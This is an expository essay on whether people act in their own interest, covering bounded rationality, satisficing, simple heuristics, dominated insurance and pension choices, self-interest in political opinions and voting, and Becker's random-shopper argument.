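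Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that economists make this decision by assuming that each person contains a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the distortions and satisfy the underlying preferences, an approach they call "preference purification". Wakker uses the same phrase approvingly. With Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto, he used prospect theory to remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from people's answers, to get closer to their true tastes.

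Infante and his colleagues object that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. Even with perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, Joe might still find cake more appealing when it is at the front of the counter. He would have made no error of fact or logic, so nothing in his reasoning would tell us which lunch he "really" prefers. His preference may depend partly on where the cake is.

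This seems right about Joe, but less so about someone who has misread a label. If the gin drinker knew that the glass held petrol, he would put it down, and we don't need to imagine a perfectly rational agent inside him to say so. A buyer who picks an insurance plan that costs more whatever happens may be making the same kind of mistake. The objection is strongest when people understand their options but still choose differently depending on how the options are presented.

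Whether people have stable preferences that economists can recover from their choices is partly an empirical question. If a person's choices vary randomly around one ranking, as in the simplest model of O'Donoghue and colleagues, an economist can average out the noise, and the inner agent is a harmless figure of speech. If the ranking itself changes with the question, averaging produces a ranking the person never had.

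Bernheim defended this kind of economics in 2021, arguing that his version doesn't assume an inner agent. He accepts that people may work out their judgements on the spot and that these may depend on context. His method, developed with Antonio Rangel, first sets aside choices in which the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. It then counts x as better for the person than y only if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks y when x is available. If the person sometimes picks x and sometimes y, the method doesn't rank them.

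So Joe's manager can't tell from his choices whether to put the fruit first. But if he always takes either the fruit or its alternative over a stale sandwich, she can conclude that he is better off without the sandwich. Similarly, suppose a student would pay at most $20 for a keyboard after writing down a low number and $50 after a high one. If she buys it for $15, she is better off on either valuation, and if she pays $60, she is worse off on either. At $35 we can't say, because she understood what the keyboard was both times and so we can't discard either valuation as a mistake.

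This approach avoids inventing preferences, but the more a person's choices vary with presentation, the less we can learn from it about what is good for her. Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to work out what people would choose if they were more rational, and instead ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want. Joe's cafeteria does well by that standard as long as it sells both cake and fruit, but the standard is less helpful to the manager, who still has to decide which to put first.

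The first step of Bernheim's method also limits what we can call a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues discuss the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they care too little about their health. We might show that a drinker didn't know the risks, or never thought about them. But if she knows exactly what the drinks may do to her and thinks they are worth it, they say, we can't prove her wrong by repeating facts she already accepts. An objective list theorist who counts health as good for everyone would still say she is harming herself. Bernheim's method can't support that verdict, because it uses her own judgement as the standard whenever she understands the options.

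People who claim that everyone acts in their own interest often add "apart from mistakes". If the only evidence of a mistake is that the act was bad for the person, this exception covers every counterexample, and the claim becomes a truism again. The check on understanding avoids this problem because a researcher can ask someone to describe her options before she chooses, and so decide whether to count the choice before knowing what it will be.

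## Bounded rationality: choosing with limited time and knowledge

A person can understand every option she looks at and still miss a better one because she stopped looking. A woman who needs home insurance might read four policies out of sixty, understand all four, and buy the fourth, although the twelfth offers the same cover for less. Whether she acted in her own interest depends on how much time and effort it would have taken to keep reading.

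Economists traditionally assumed that people know their options, can rank all possible outcomes, and can work out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people do, or even can, make these calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He wanted a theory of how people choose sensibly with the information and computing power they have. According to Competition Policy International, the name "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, in a book of his papers.

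### Good enough

Simon described a procedure that he later called "satisficing":

1. Set an aspiration level, which is the least you would find satisfactory.
2. Look at the options one at a time.
3. Take the first one that reaches the level.
4. If satisfactory options are hard to find, lower the level. If they are easy to find, raise it.

His example is a man selling his house who would be satisfied with anything over $15,000. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but the offers arrive one by one, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next. So he accepts an offer of $16,000. The procedure also works for options that are hard to compare. Someone choosing between jobs can set one acceptable level for salary and another for climate, and take the first job that meets both, without deciding how much money a warm winter is worth.

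When a search goes badly, a person can also look for new options instead of lowering her aims. Simon gave some students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were very reluctant to stick to the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game (eight by each player) can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions.

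But a satisficer's choices can depend on the order in which she finds the options. Her choices may then fit no single ranking of the options, like those of the diner who always orders the first dish on the menu. This does her little harm if she likes the satisfactory options about equally.

### One good reason

Simon thought that limited minds have to put up with simplification. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a full calculation. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a rule of thumb "ecologically rational" to the extent that it suits the environment where people use it. They judge a rule by how well it works there, not by whether the resulting judgements are coherent.

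One of their rules, Take The Best, is for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies it to judging which of two American cities has more homeless people per million. Someone using the rule has six yes-or-no clues, ranked by how often each has pointed to the right city when the two cities differed on it. She goes down the list until she reaches a clue on which the cities differ, chooses the city it favours, and ignores the remaining clues.

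The best clue is rent control, which points to the right city 90 per cent of the time. Los Angeles has it and Chicago doesn't, so she correctly picks Los Angeles. When she compares Chicago with New Orleans, neither has rent control, so she moves on to the next clue, a shortage of vacant homes. Only Chicago has one, so she correctly picks Chicago. When she compares Chicago with New York, she wrongly picks New York because it has rent control.

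The researchers compared Take The Best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every clue and adds up the results. They used 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates. On the data used to set up the two methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and Take The Best 75 per cent. On new data, Take The Best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent. Take The Best used an average of 2.4 clues, out of an average of 7.7 available.

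Regression did worse on new data because it has to estimate a weight for every clue. When the sample is small, some of those weights reflect chance patterns in the sample, a problem statisticians call overfitting. But the clue that predicts best in the sample usually predicts well on new data too.

Other methods sometimes do better than Take The Best. No weighted sum can beat it when each clue has more weight than all the lesser ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, but only four of the 20 data sets were like that. When there are plenty of useful clues, counting how many favour each city works better. A method that estimates how the clues depend on one another was, on average, up to three percentage points more accurate than Take The Best, though it took days of computing time.

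These comparisons show how well the rule would work, but not whether people use it. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested that by asking people to judge which of two companies was the safer borrower. Participants' choices came to fit Take The Best more often when the feedback mostly agreed with it, and less often when the feedback favoured weighing up all the clues. So people seem to learn, at least roughly, when one good clue is enough to decide.

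### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, combine the benefits and costs of a way of deciding in one formula. In simplified form, the best procedure is

h* = the h that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

Here h is any procedure the person can use, u is the utility of its result, and E is the expected value. The cost includes whatever else she could have done with the time and attention.

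Suppose the elaborate method is right three percentage points more often than Take The Best. If a right answer is worth £10, the extra accuracy is worth 0.03 × £10 = 30p, so anyone who would lose more than 30p by thinking harder should use the simple rule. For a right answer worth £10,000, the extra accuracy is worth £300, which may justify a good deal more thought.

Satisficing can also be the best procedure by this standard. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable threshold for "good enough" is optimal for certain problems in which getting information takes time or effort. Simon had considered weighing benefits against time and effort in this way, but his main point was that people generally don't know how much time and effort a decision will take.

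### When to stop looking

A search problem shows how much depends on those costs. A woman is selling a bicycle, and each offer she gets is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. Earlier offers stay open. If her best offer so far is £r, the chance that the next one beats it is (100 − r)/100, and an offer that beats it does so by (100 − r)/2 on average. One more look therefore gains her

(100 − r)/100 × (100 − r)/2 = (100 − r)²/200.

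She should keep looking as long as the expected gain from another look is more than its cost. If a look costs her £2 in time and trouble, she should stop once r reaches £80, where (100 − r)² = 400. If it costs her £8, she should stop at £60, where (100 − r)² = 1,600.

Suppose we see someone take the first offer of £60 or more. She may hate dealing with buyers so much that each look costs her £8, in which case she is doing as well as she can. Or a look may cost her only £2, and she may take the offer because she thinks £60 is a decent price for a bicycle. On average, she will then see 2.5 offers and sell for about £80, leaving £75 after costs. If she had held out for £80, she would have seen five offers on average and sold for about £90, leaving £80. Satisficing costs her £5 in this second case, but we can't tell from the sale which case she is in.

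We can make any stopping point look optimal by choosing the right cost of looking again. Taking the first offer, however low, is optimal if that cost is £50, and holding out for £95 is optimal if it is 12.5p. If a seller turns down £70 for one bicycle and accepts £50 for another just like it, we can say that she was busier the second time. As long as we infer her costs from when she stops, nothing she does could show that she stopped too soon. The same difficulty arises when economists invent hidden prices to explain differences in taste. Here too, we can't separate a person's aims from her way of pursuing them just by watching her.

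We can help distinguish an optimiser from a satisficer by changing the cost of looking. Suppose a website starts charging sellers £2 for each offer they receive. An optimiser whose cost per offer rises from £8 to £10 should lower her threshold to about £55. A satisficer who wants £60 has no reason to change her target unless good offers become harder to find. If we instead doubled the range of offers and told both sellers, the optimiser should immediately hold out for about £143, while the satisficer might still accept £60 at first and raise her target only as good offers came in.

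### Beliefs and goals do most of the work

Simon thought that economists and political scientists overestimated how much the assumption of rationality contributed to their predictions. In *Human Nature in Politics*, Simon (1985) used examples from political science to compare bounded rationality with the economists' version of rationality, and concluded that the predictions came mainly from auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about people's goals. He argued that without a lot of research to get those assumptions right, the principle that people are rational has "little power to make valid predictions".

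The bicycle sale illustrates his point. Raising the seller's assumed cost from £2 to £8 lowers the predicted threshold by £20, but replacing an optimiser who has a cost of £8 with a satisficer who wants £60 leaves the threshold unchanged. Her beliefs matter as much as her costs. A seller with a cost of £2 who wrongly thinks that nobody will offer more than £80 should stop at about £62. To predict what any of these sellers will do, we have to find out what looking costs her and what offers she expects.

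The assumption that she optimises still implies that she will accept less when looking becomes more expensive, whatever her initial costs were. But this prediction also assumes that her expectations about offers haven't changed.

### Deciding how long to decide

Optimising the search takes time, because the seller has to learn what offers to expect, estimate her costs, and do some algebra to work out that she should stop at £80. So she should first decide whether the calculation is worth doing, but that decision also takes time, and so on. If she had to optimise how long she spent on each decision, she could never start.

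Todd and Gigerenzer make a version of this objection. They say that following the advice to stop searching when the costs outweigh the benefits can take even more knowledge and computation than choosing without any limits. Simon's house seller has the same difficulty. The lowest offer he should accept today is the amount he can expect to get if he doesn't sell today and makes the best decisions from then on. To calculate that, he needs almost complete information about the offers he might receive in future.

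One reply is to give up optimising. Simon suggests that a real seller will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust the price until he gets an offer he accepts, without calculating probabilities. This ends the regress because he is following a rule, but we can no longer assume that he gets the best available result. Todd and Gigerenzer point out that some forms of satisficing still require a lot of thought, for example about where to set the aspiration level, so the rule has to be easy to follow.

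Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve the formula themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already mostly solved it for them. They think a person just uses a rule that has served her well before or that she has copied from someone else. This is plausible for buying groceries, which people do every week, but less so for selling a house, which most people do only a few times in their lives. Lieder and Griffiths accept that learning and evolution have limits too, so they expect even a person who makes good use of her resources to sometimes be too hasty and sometimes overthink.

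Their reply ends the regress but gives researchers another way to explain away failures. If a procedure works badly, they can say it may have suited the conditions in which our ancestors lived. Lieder and Griffiths suggest this may be why people are bad at memorising ten-digit numbers. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs evidence about those conditions other than the failure itself.

We also need independent evidence of the costs. Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article complained that researchers have no principled way to decide which mental limits to assume. Lieder and Griffiths agree that this is a serious gap, but say their method already requires researchers to base assumed limits on evidence or to test them. Researchers can, for example, time how long people take over each step of a mental task, then use those times to predict how they will handle a different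 task. For the bicycle seller, we could ask how much she would pay someone else to deal with a buyer. We would still be inferring a cost from a choice, but not from the choice we want to explain, so we could use it to predict when she will stop and then check whether we were right.

Such predictions sometimes fail. In one kind of experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots, judge whether more of them are going left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out how much evidence someone should collect before answering, and people collect more than that. We could say that people hate making errors and so benefit from being careful, but we would then have to measure how much they hate it.

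### Knitters choosing dresses and ponchos

Other researchers ask which procedures could have produced a person's choices, leaving thinking costs aside. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analyses two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from every possible set of two, three or four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from sets of two, four or five ponchos. Everyone received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn in the colour they had chosen.

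Akgün and Gerasimou compare a single ranking with three models of bounded rationality:

- **Shortlisting.** The person rules out some options by one criterion, then chooses among the rest by another.
- **Limited attention.** She has a single ranking but doesn't notice every option. Removing an option she hadn't noticed makes no difference to which others she notices.
- **Overwhelming choice.** She has a single ranking but may overlook options when there are many. Any option she notices in a large set, she also notices in a smaller one.

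A single ranking is a special case of all three models, so each model fits everyone a single ranking fits. The table also shows how many people each model would fit if they chose at random, which is the "area" in Selten's measure of predictive success.

| Model | Dresses: people fitted (of 277) | Dresses: random choosers fitted | Ponchos: people fitted (of 336) | Ponchos: random choosers fitted |
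|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 195 | 0.1% | 169 | 0.002% |
| Shortlisting | 199 | 1.2% | 185 | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 246 | 35% | 273 | 21% |
| Limited attention | 270 | 37% | 336 | 100% |

There are 24 ways to rank four dresses and 20,736 ways to choose one dress from each of the 11 sets, so someone choosing at random will fit a single ranking about one time in 860.

The limited-attention model fits everyone who chose ponchos, but it would have fitted them whatever they chose. Nobody chose from sets of three ponchos, so we can assume whatever makes the model fit about what people would have noticed in those sets. The model's fit to the dress choices is more informative, though it also fits more than a third of random choosers. We can score each model by taking the share of all participants it fits and subtracting the share of random choosers it fits. For the dresses, the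 scores are 0.70 for a single ranking, 0.71 for shortlisting and 0.61 for limited attention. For the ponchos, overwhelming choice has the highest score, at 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a single ranking.

Many of the people whose choices didn't fit a single ranking came close. Of the 82 whose dress choices didn't fit, 56 would have fitted if one of their 11 choices had been different. Of the 167 whose poncho choices didn't fit, 133 would have fitted if one or two of their 16 choices had been different. Fewer than one in 40 people choosing at random would come as close. So about nine in ten participants in each experiment either fitted a single ranking or may have had one and made one or two mistakes.

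It matters which explanation is right, because different explanations can imply different preferences. Suppose a woman picks a red dress over a blue one, the blue over a green one, the green over the red, and the red when all three are on offer. One shortlisting explanation is that she likes green best, then red, then blue, but rules out the green dress whenever the blue one is there. A limited-attention explanation is that she likes red best, then blue, then green, but doesn't notice the red dress when only the green one is beside it. An overwhelming-choice explanation is that she likes blue best, then green, then red, but overlooks the blue dress whenever the red one is there, and also overlooks the green one when all three are on offer. All three explanations fit all her choices, but each implies a different favourite. To find out which dress she likes best, we would have to ask her or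 record which dresses she looked at.

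## What self-interest predicts once benefit and setting are fixed

Suppose we measure benefit in money, judge it by the facts, and count only what a woman herself gains over the coming year. The claim that people act in their own interest then predicts that she will choose the option that leaves her with more money. If one option does so whatever happens, we can test the prediction without knowing her tastes, such as which dress she likes best.

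### Health plans that always cost more

Some American employers offer a choice of this kind between health plans. A deductible is the amount a patient has to pay for treatment in a year before the insurer starts to contribute. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a deductible of $1,000 and the other has a deductible of $500 and costs $700 a year more. An employee who stays healthy is $700 worse off with the second plan. If she falls badly ill, the lower deductible saves her $500, so she is still $200 worse off. Economists say the first plan dominates the second, because it is cheaper however much treatment she needs.

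In 2017 Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor published a study of 23,894 employees at an American firm who had chosen from a large menu of health plans. The plans differed only in their price and in how much of the cost of treatment the employee paid. For nearly every plan with a lower deductible, an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible was a better deal. Most employees chose a dominated plan, meaning one that was a worse deal than another on the menu, and their overspending came to 24 per cent of what they paid for their plans. Employees on low incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most employees who chose one didn't switch to a better plan the next year.

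No belief about one's own health can justify such a choice, because the cheaper plan is better both for people who expect to be ill and for people who expect to be healthy. But a mistaken belief about how insurance works could explain it. In follow-up experiments with hypothetical choices, the length of the menu wasn't the main problem, and most people didn't want a low deductible for its own sake once they understood what it cost them. Many of these employees were therefore probably trying to save money and failing.

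The firm was not unusual. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) looked at employers that offer both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan was the better deal across a wide range of medical needs, typically by more than $500 a year. They suggest that employers pass on the difference in average cost between the two plans. If people who expect to need treatment prefer low deductibles, those plans will cost more per person, and a healthy employee who joins one will pay for her colleagues' treatment as well as her own.

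### Pension money left unclaimed

Many American employers add money to an employee's pension when she pays in some of her own. Young workers may have good reasons to decline, because they usually can't withdraw their own money for decades without a penalty. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, therefore looked at workers over 59½, who could withdraw their money at any time for any reason. If the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, a worker over that age can pay in $1,000, receive $500, and take her $1,000 back. Even someone who wants to spend everything she earns this year gains by doing this.

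At the average firm, 36 per cent of the eligible older workers contributed too little to receive the full employer match. They missed out on an average of $507 a year, or 1.6 per cent of their pay. The researchers then sent some workers a survey that explained what they were losing. Those who completed it raised their contributions by 0.67 per cent of their income, a change small enough to be due to chance.

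Filling in the forms takes time, and a worker who values an afternoon at more than $507 may be right not to do it. Probably few people on ordinary wages value an afternoon that highly. But if we assume they must because they didn't fill in the forms, we are again inferring the value of their time from the choice it is supposed to explain.

How an employer sets up the scheme seems to matter at least as much as the money. *Less is not more*, a study of pension information, reviews earlier research in which the offer of matching money raised contributions by only 0.7 percentage points of pay. In one company that enrolled its staff automatically, 61 per cent stayed at the contribution rate the company had picked. *Less is not more* also describes Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises. Those who joined raised their saving from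 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay by the fourth rise, while those who didn't join saved about 6 per cent. Because employees chose whether to join, some of those who did might have increased their saving anyway.

People who make poor choices about health insurance may also make poor choices about pensions. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) follows employees of a large public university from 2014 to 2017 and treats the two problems as linked. If the same people lose money on both, the jargon of health insurance can't fully explain their poor choices.

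Still, at the average firm nearly two thirds of the older workers took all the money their employer offered. The evidence is consistent with most people taking free money when it is easy to get, but it contradicts the claim that people don't leave free money behind.

### Do political opinions follow the wallet?

Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980) tested whether American voters favour policies that would make them better off in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*. They covered unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, which meant sending children to schools in other neighbourhoods to mix black and white pupils. A personal stake in an issue made very little difference to what voters thought about it. Whether they were liberal or conservative, and which party they identified with, mattered much more.

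David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed many such studies around 1990 and came to the same conclusion. They counted something as self-interest only if it affected the material well-being of a person or her immediate family fairly soon. They allowed for exceptions to their conclusion where the stakes were large and obvious, as in 1978, when Californian homeowners were especially keen on a ballot measure that cut their property taxes.

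Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban dispute this in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*. They used a large, representative American survey to check a claim from the literature that unemployed people do not support policies that would help them. About three quarters of the unemployed thought the government should ensure a decent standard of living for unemployed people, compared with less than half of full-time workers. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers.

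Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose 5 per cent of the people in a survey are unemployed, and 75 per cent of them support a policy that only 45 per cent of everyone else supports. That 30-point gap is large, but the correlation between being unemployed and supporting the policy is only about 0.13, so unemployment accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in opinion. Most of the disagreement is among the other 95 per cent. Researchers who ask whether the unemployed think differently will therefore give self-interest much more weight than those who ask why Americans disagree.

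### What counts as an interest

The rest of the dispute is largely about which benefits to count. Weeden and Kurzban replace self-interest with "inclusive interests". The table applies the usual definition and theirs to four of their examples.

| Who holds which opinion | Usual definition | Weeden and Kurzban |
|---|---|---|
| An unemployed person favours unemployment benefits | Self-interest | An interest |
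| A member of a religious minority opposes discrimination against it | Group interest | An interest |
| Someone with a job she may lose favours unemployment insurance | Neither | An interest |
| Someone who has casual sex and wants to delay having children favours legal abortion | Neither | An interest |

They have a good argument about the second case. Unemployment benefits and bans on discrimination both help many strangers as well as the person who supports them, so it seems arbitrary to call support for only one of them self-interested.

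But the wider they make the list, the less their result supports the claim that people look after themselves. In a 2017 paper, quoted in the National Speech & Debate Association's *BQ Sample Affirmative 1*, they ask whether their view is about self-interest and answer, "In a sense, no." They think people evolved to serve their genes, which can involve making sacrifices for relatives.

In *Conspiracy Theory*, a review of Weeden and Kurzban's book, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that they don't ask how large each interest is. He imagines people who volunteer at a soup kitchen every week and get one free lunch at McDonald's a year. The lunch can't explain why they volunteer, because nobody would work 52 days for a hamburger. He accuses Weeden and Kurzban of similar reasoning about rich voters who support abortion rights. When these voters choose Democrats, Weeden and Kurzban conclude that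 their interest in abortion must outweigh their interest in low taxes. If the vote is the only evidence of which interest is greater, that conclusion just restates the truism that people most want whatever they choose.

Caplan's other complaint is about statistics. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he says that he would change his mind if the effects of people's interests shrank by less than a quarter after researchers took account of ideology, and if ideology itself turned out to matter little. An example with made-up figures shows why the two sides disagree about this test. Suppose 70 per cent of rich people and 40 per cent of poor people oppose a tax:

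| | Conservatives opposed | Liberals opposed | Share who are conservative | All opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 85% | 25% | 3 in 4 | 70% |
| Poor | 80% | 20% | 1 in 3 | 40% |

The gap between rich and poor is 30 points overall, but only 5 points among people who share an ideology. If being rich made people conservative, money accounts for all 30 points, and comparing only people who share an ideology hides most of its effect. If rich people inherited their conservatism from their parents along with the money, money accounts for only 5. The survey results would be the same in either case, so Caplan's test would be fair only if we already knew that interests don't shape ideology.

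Self-interest sometimes does predict people's political views. In December 1969 the United States held a draft lottery that gave each young man a number based on his birth date, and those with low numbers were more likely to have to fight in Vietnam. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker reported in 2011 that men with low numbers became more opposed to the war than men with high ones, and also more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic. Because chance decided the numbers, upbringing can't explain the difference. Few policies threaten anyone as directly as the draft did, so we shouldn't expect a small tax change to have the same effect.

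An experiment in the *American Political Science Review* used age limits to separate self-interest from group loyalty. If a plan to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, spares everyone above a certain age, two people of nearly the same age can have very different stakes in it. PoliSciData's *Separating Self-Interest from Group Bias* reports clear effects of self-interest among older people who faced the cuts, and similar signs among young people just too old to qualify for a hypothetical plan to cancel student debt. Both policies would mostly help or harm people much like those judging them, so sympathy for one's own age group does not easily explain the difference.

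### Voting against one's interests

In *What's the Matter with Kansas?* (2004), the journalist Thomas Frank argued that concern about issues such as abortion led working-class Kansans to vote for a party that harmed them economically. People often describe this as voting against one's interests.

A cleaner in Kansas would be $800 a year better off under the Democrats' tax plan, but she votes Republican because she thinks abortion is wrong. A critic who says she is voting against her own interest is right if benefit means money, but wrong on a desire theory that counts every desire, provided that she cares more about abortion than about the $800. If she also believes that the Democrats' plan would close the hospital where she works, she thinks her vote protects her income, and the critic should argue with her about whether the plan would close it.

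The charge also tends to be one-sided. A banker who votes for higher taxes on bankers gives up money too, but critics seldom accuse him of misunderstanding his interests. They assume that he has principles and that the cleaner has made a mistake. We would need evidence about each of them to know whether that is right.

Judging a vote by what it does for the voter is also difficult because a single vote is so unlikely to change the result. Even in a closely fought state, the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is perhaps one in 10 million. If a Democratic victory would bring the cleaner $3,200 over four years, voting for it gains her an expected $3,200 / 10,000,000, or about a thirtieth of a cent. She loses practically nothing by voting on principle instead. She also has little reason to check whether the hospital would close, which makes motivated belief easy.

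Someone who cares about other people has much more reason to vote. If she thinks the right result would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, her vote has an expected value to the country of 300,000,000 × $100 / 10,000,000 = $3,000. This makes it less surprising that people vote based on what they think is good for the country. Weeden and Kurzban don't claim to know why people vote. Nearly all their evidence is about opinions, and they say that people tend to favour policies that help themselves, whatever the reason.

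### Expecting others to be selfish

People may think self-interest influences behaviour more than it does. In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, either unpaid or for $15. Of those offered no money, 63 per cent said yes, compared with 73 per cent of those offered $15. When students guessed how many of their fellow students would agree, their average guesses were 33 per cent without payment and 62 per cent with it, so they overestimated the effect of the money about threefold. In another of the studies, people overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about smoking restrictions.

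The finding has replicated well. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated both studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain, and found the same errors in both countries. The overestimate was a little under 0.6 standard deviations for blood donation and about 0.8 for smoking. People who cared more about others' needs made the same mistake as everyone else. FORRT's *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the studies.

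All of these studies compare guesses about others with what people *say* they would do, and people may flatter themselves. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. 
Some 83 per cent expected to buy one, and on average the students thought 56 per cent of their peers would. Only 43 per cent did. The students' guess was too cynical about what their peers would say, but it was still higher than the share who bought a daffodil. Self-flattery could also account for part of Miller and Ratner's result, if students who would give blood only for money don't like to admit it. It is less likely to explain the result on smoking, where people lose nothing by saying what they think.

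*The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001) argues that belief in the power of self-interest is partly self-fulfilling. Miller says that people in Western cultures think self-interest is, and ought to be, a powerful motive, so they act and talk as though they cared more about material gain than they do. Ratner and Miller found that people were less willing to campaign on an issue in which they had no personal stake, even when they felt as strongly about it as people who had one, partly because they expected others to find it odd. In a later study by Miller, John Holmes and Melvin Lerner, people gave more to charity when they got a candle in return, seemingly because they wanted an excuse to be generous.

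Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes the belief Miller has in mind as a pseudo-scientific folk theory. A mistaken belief about human nature can be widespread without being a social norm. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, a social norm exists when enough people are willing to follow a rule provided that they expect others to follow it and to think they ought to. Buchter, in *Promoting social norms*, uses that definition to argue that economics textbooks can promote a norm of self-interest among students. Students who choose economics may be more selfish to begin with, so a test would have to follow the same students before and after the course and compare them with similar students who took something else.

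If Miller is even partly right, some behaviour that looks selfish is weak evidence for egoism. For example, a man who refuses to work for a charity unless it pays him may be trying not to look foolish.

### Prices and pay

The claim that people act in their own interest is much more accurate when it means only that they will do more of something when it pays more and less when it costs more. In rich countries, a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes reduces smoking by about 4 per cent, even though cigarettes are addictive. When the American company Safelite began to pay its windscreen fitters for each windscreen instead of by the hour, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. The economist Edward Lazear estimated that about half of this came from the same people working faster, and most of the rest from faster workers joining or staying.

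Money also affects blood donation, regardless of what students say about it. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that more people came when there was a gift, and even more came when the gift was worth more. But many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without gifts, so studying each drive separately would have exaggerated the effect on the total blood supply.

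There are exceptions. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded some day-care centres in Haifa to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they went on doing so after the fines stopped. Parents may have felt less guilty about keeping the staff waiting once the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. If so, the fine gave them a financial reason to be on time but weakened the guilt that had discouraged lateness. That explanation is plausible, but we would have to measure the guilt to be sure.

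People who respond to prices aren't necessarily selfish. Some of Andreoni and Miller's students gave more when giving cost them less.

### Becker's random shoppers

Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that demand for a good will fall when its price rises even if the buyers have no aims.

Suppose 10,000 shoppers each have £10 to spend on tea at £1 a packet and coffee at £2. Each divides her money at random, with every split equally likely. A shopper can buy between 0 and 5 packets of coffee, so on average she buys 2.5, and together they buy about 25,000. Chance will rarely move that total by more than 300 either way. If the price of coffee then rises to £4, the most anyone can buy is 2.5 packets, the average falls to 1.25, and total sales fall to about 12,500. A shopkeeper would see demand fall smoothly as the price rose, although none of his customers was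 trying to save money.

They would buy less coffee even if the price rise had not made them poorer. To show this, Becker gave his imaginary shoppers enough extra money to buy what they had bought on average before, which was 5 packets of tea and 2.5 of coffee. With coffee now at £4, those purchases cost 5 + 2.5 × 4 = £15. With £15 each, the random shoppers buy an average of £7.50 / £4 = 1.875 packets of coffee, which is still less than 2.5. Together, the higher price and the extra money remove the options with the most coffee and add some with more tea.

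Becker also considered people who stick to their habits whenever they can. A shopper who used to buy 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee would now need £18 to buy the same, so even with £15 she has to change. One who bought 8 of tea and 1 of coffee needs only £12 and can carry on as before. The price rise forces only the heavier coffee buyers to change, so coffee sales will tend to fall.

On average, the random shoppers buy exactly what one person would buy if she maximised the number of packets of tea multiplied by the number of packets of coffee. Those averages satisfy GARP at any prices, but many of the shoppers would violate it if we followed each of them for long enough. So an orderly market doesn't show that the individuals in it are coherent, let alone that they look after their own interests.

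Becker undermined the argument from falling demand to rational buyers, since almost any theory of buyers with limited budgets predicts that demand for a good will fall as its price rises. He didn't show that real shoppers choose at random, and the evidence is against it. If they did, average spending on each good would stay the same whatever its price, so a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes would reduce smoking by about 9 per cent. The actual figure is 4 per cent. In experiments, people also violate GARP much less often than simulated random choosers do.

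Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, replied in the same year that Becker had explained only how buyers respond to a price once it has changed. If a shop runs out of coffee, somebody has to notice and offer or charge more before the price can rise. Kirzner thought that people who act at random would never learn from such disappointments, so they could not move prices towards the level where supply meets demand.

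Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested something close to this in 1993, with computer programs that made random bids and offers in a simulated market. The programs' only limit was that they could not pay more for a unit than it was worth to them or sell one for less than it had cost. They captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did in the same market. When Gode and Sunder removed the ban on losing trades, the programs did much worse. Dave Cliff later showed that the programs' prices can settle well away from the predicted level when supply and demand have different shapes, so Kirzner was at least partly right about prices.
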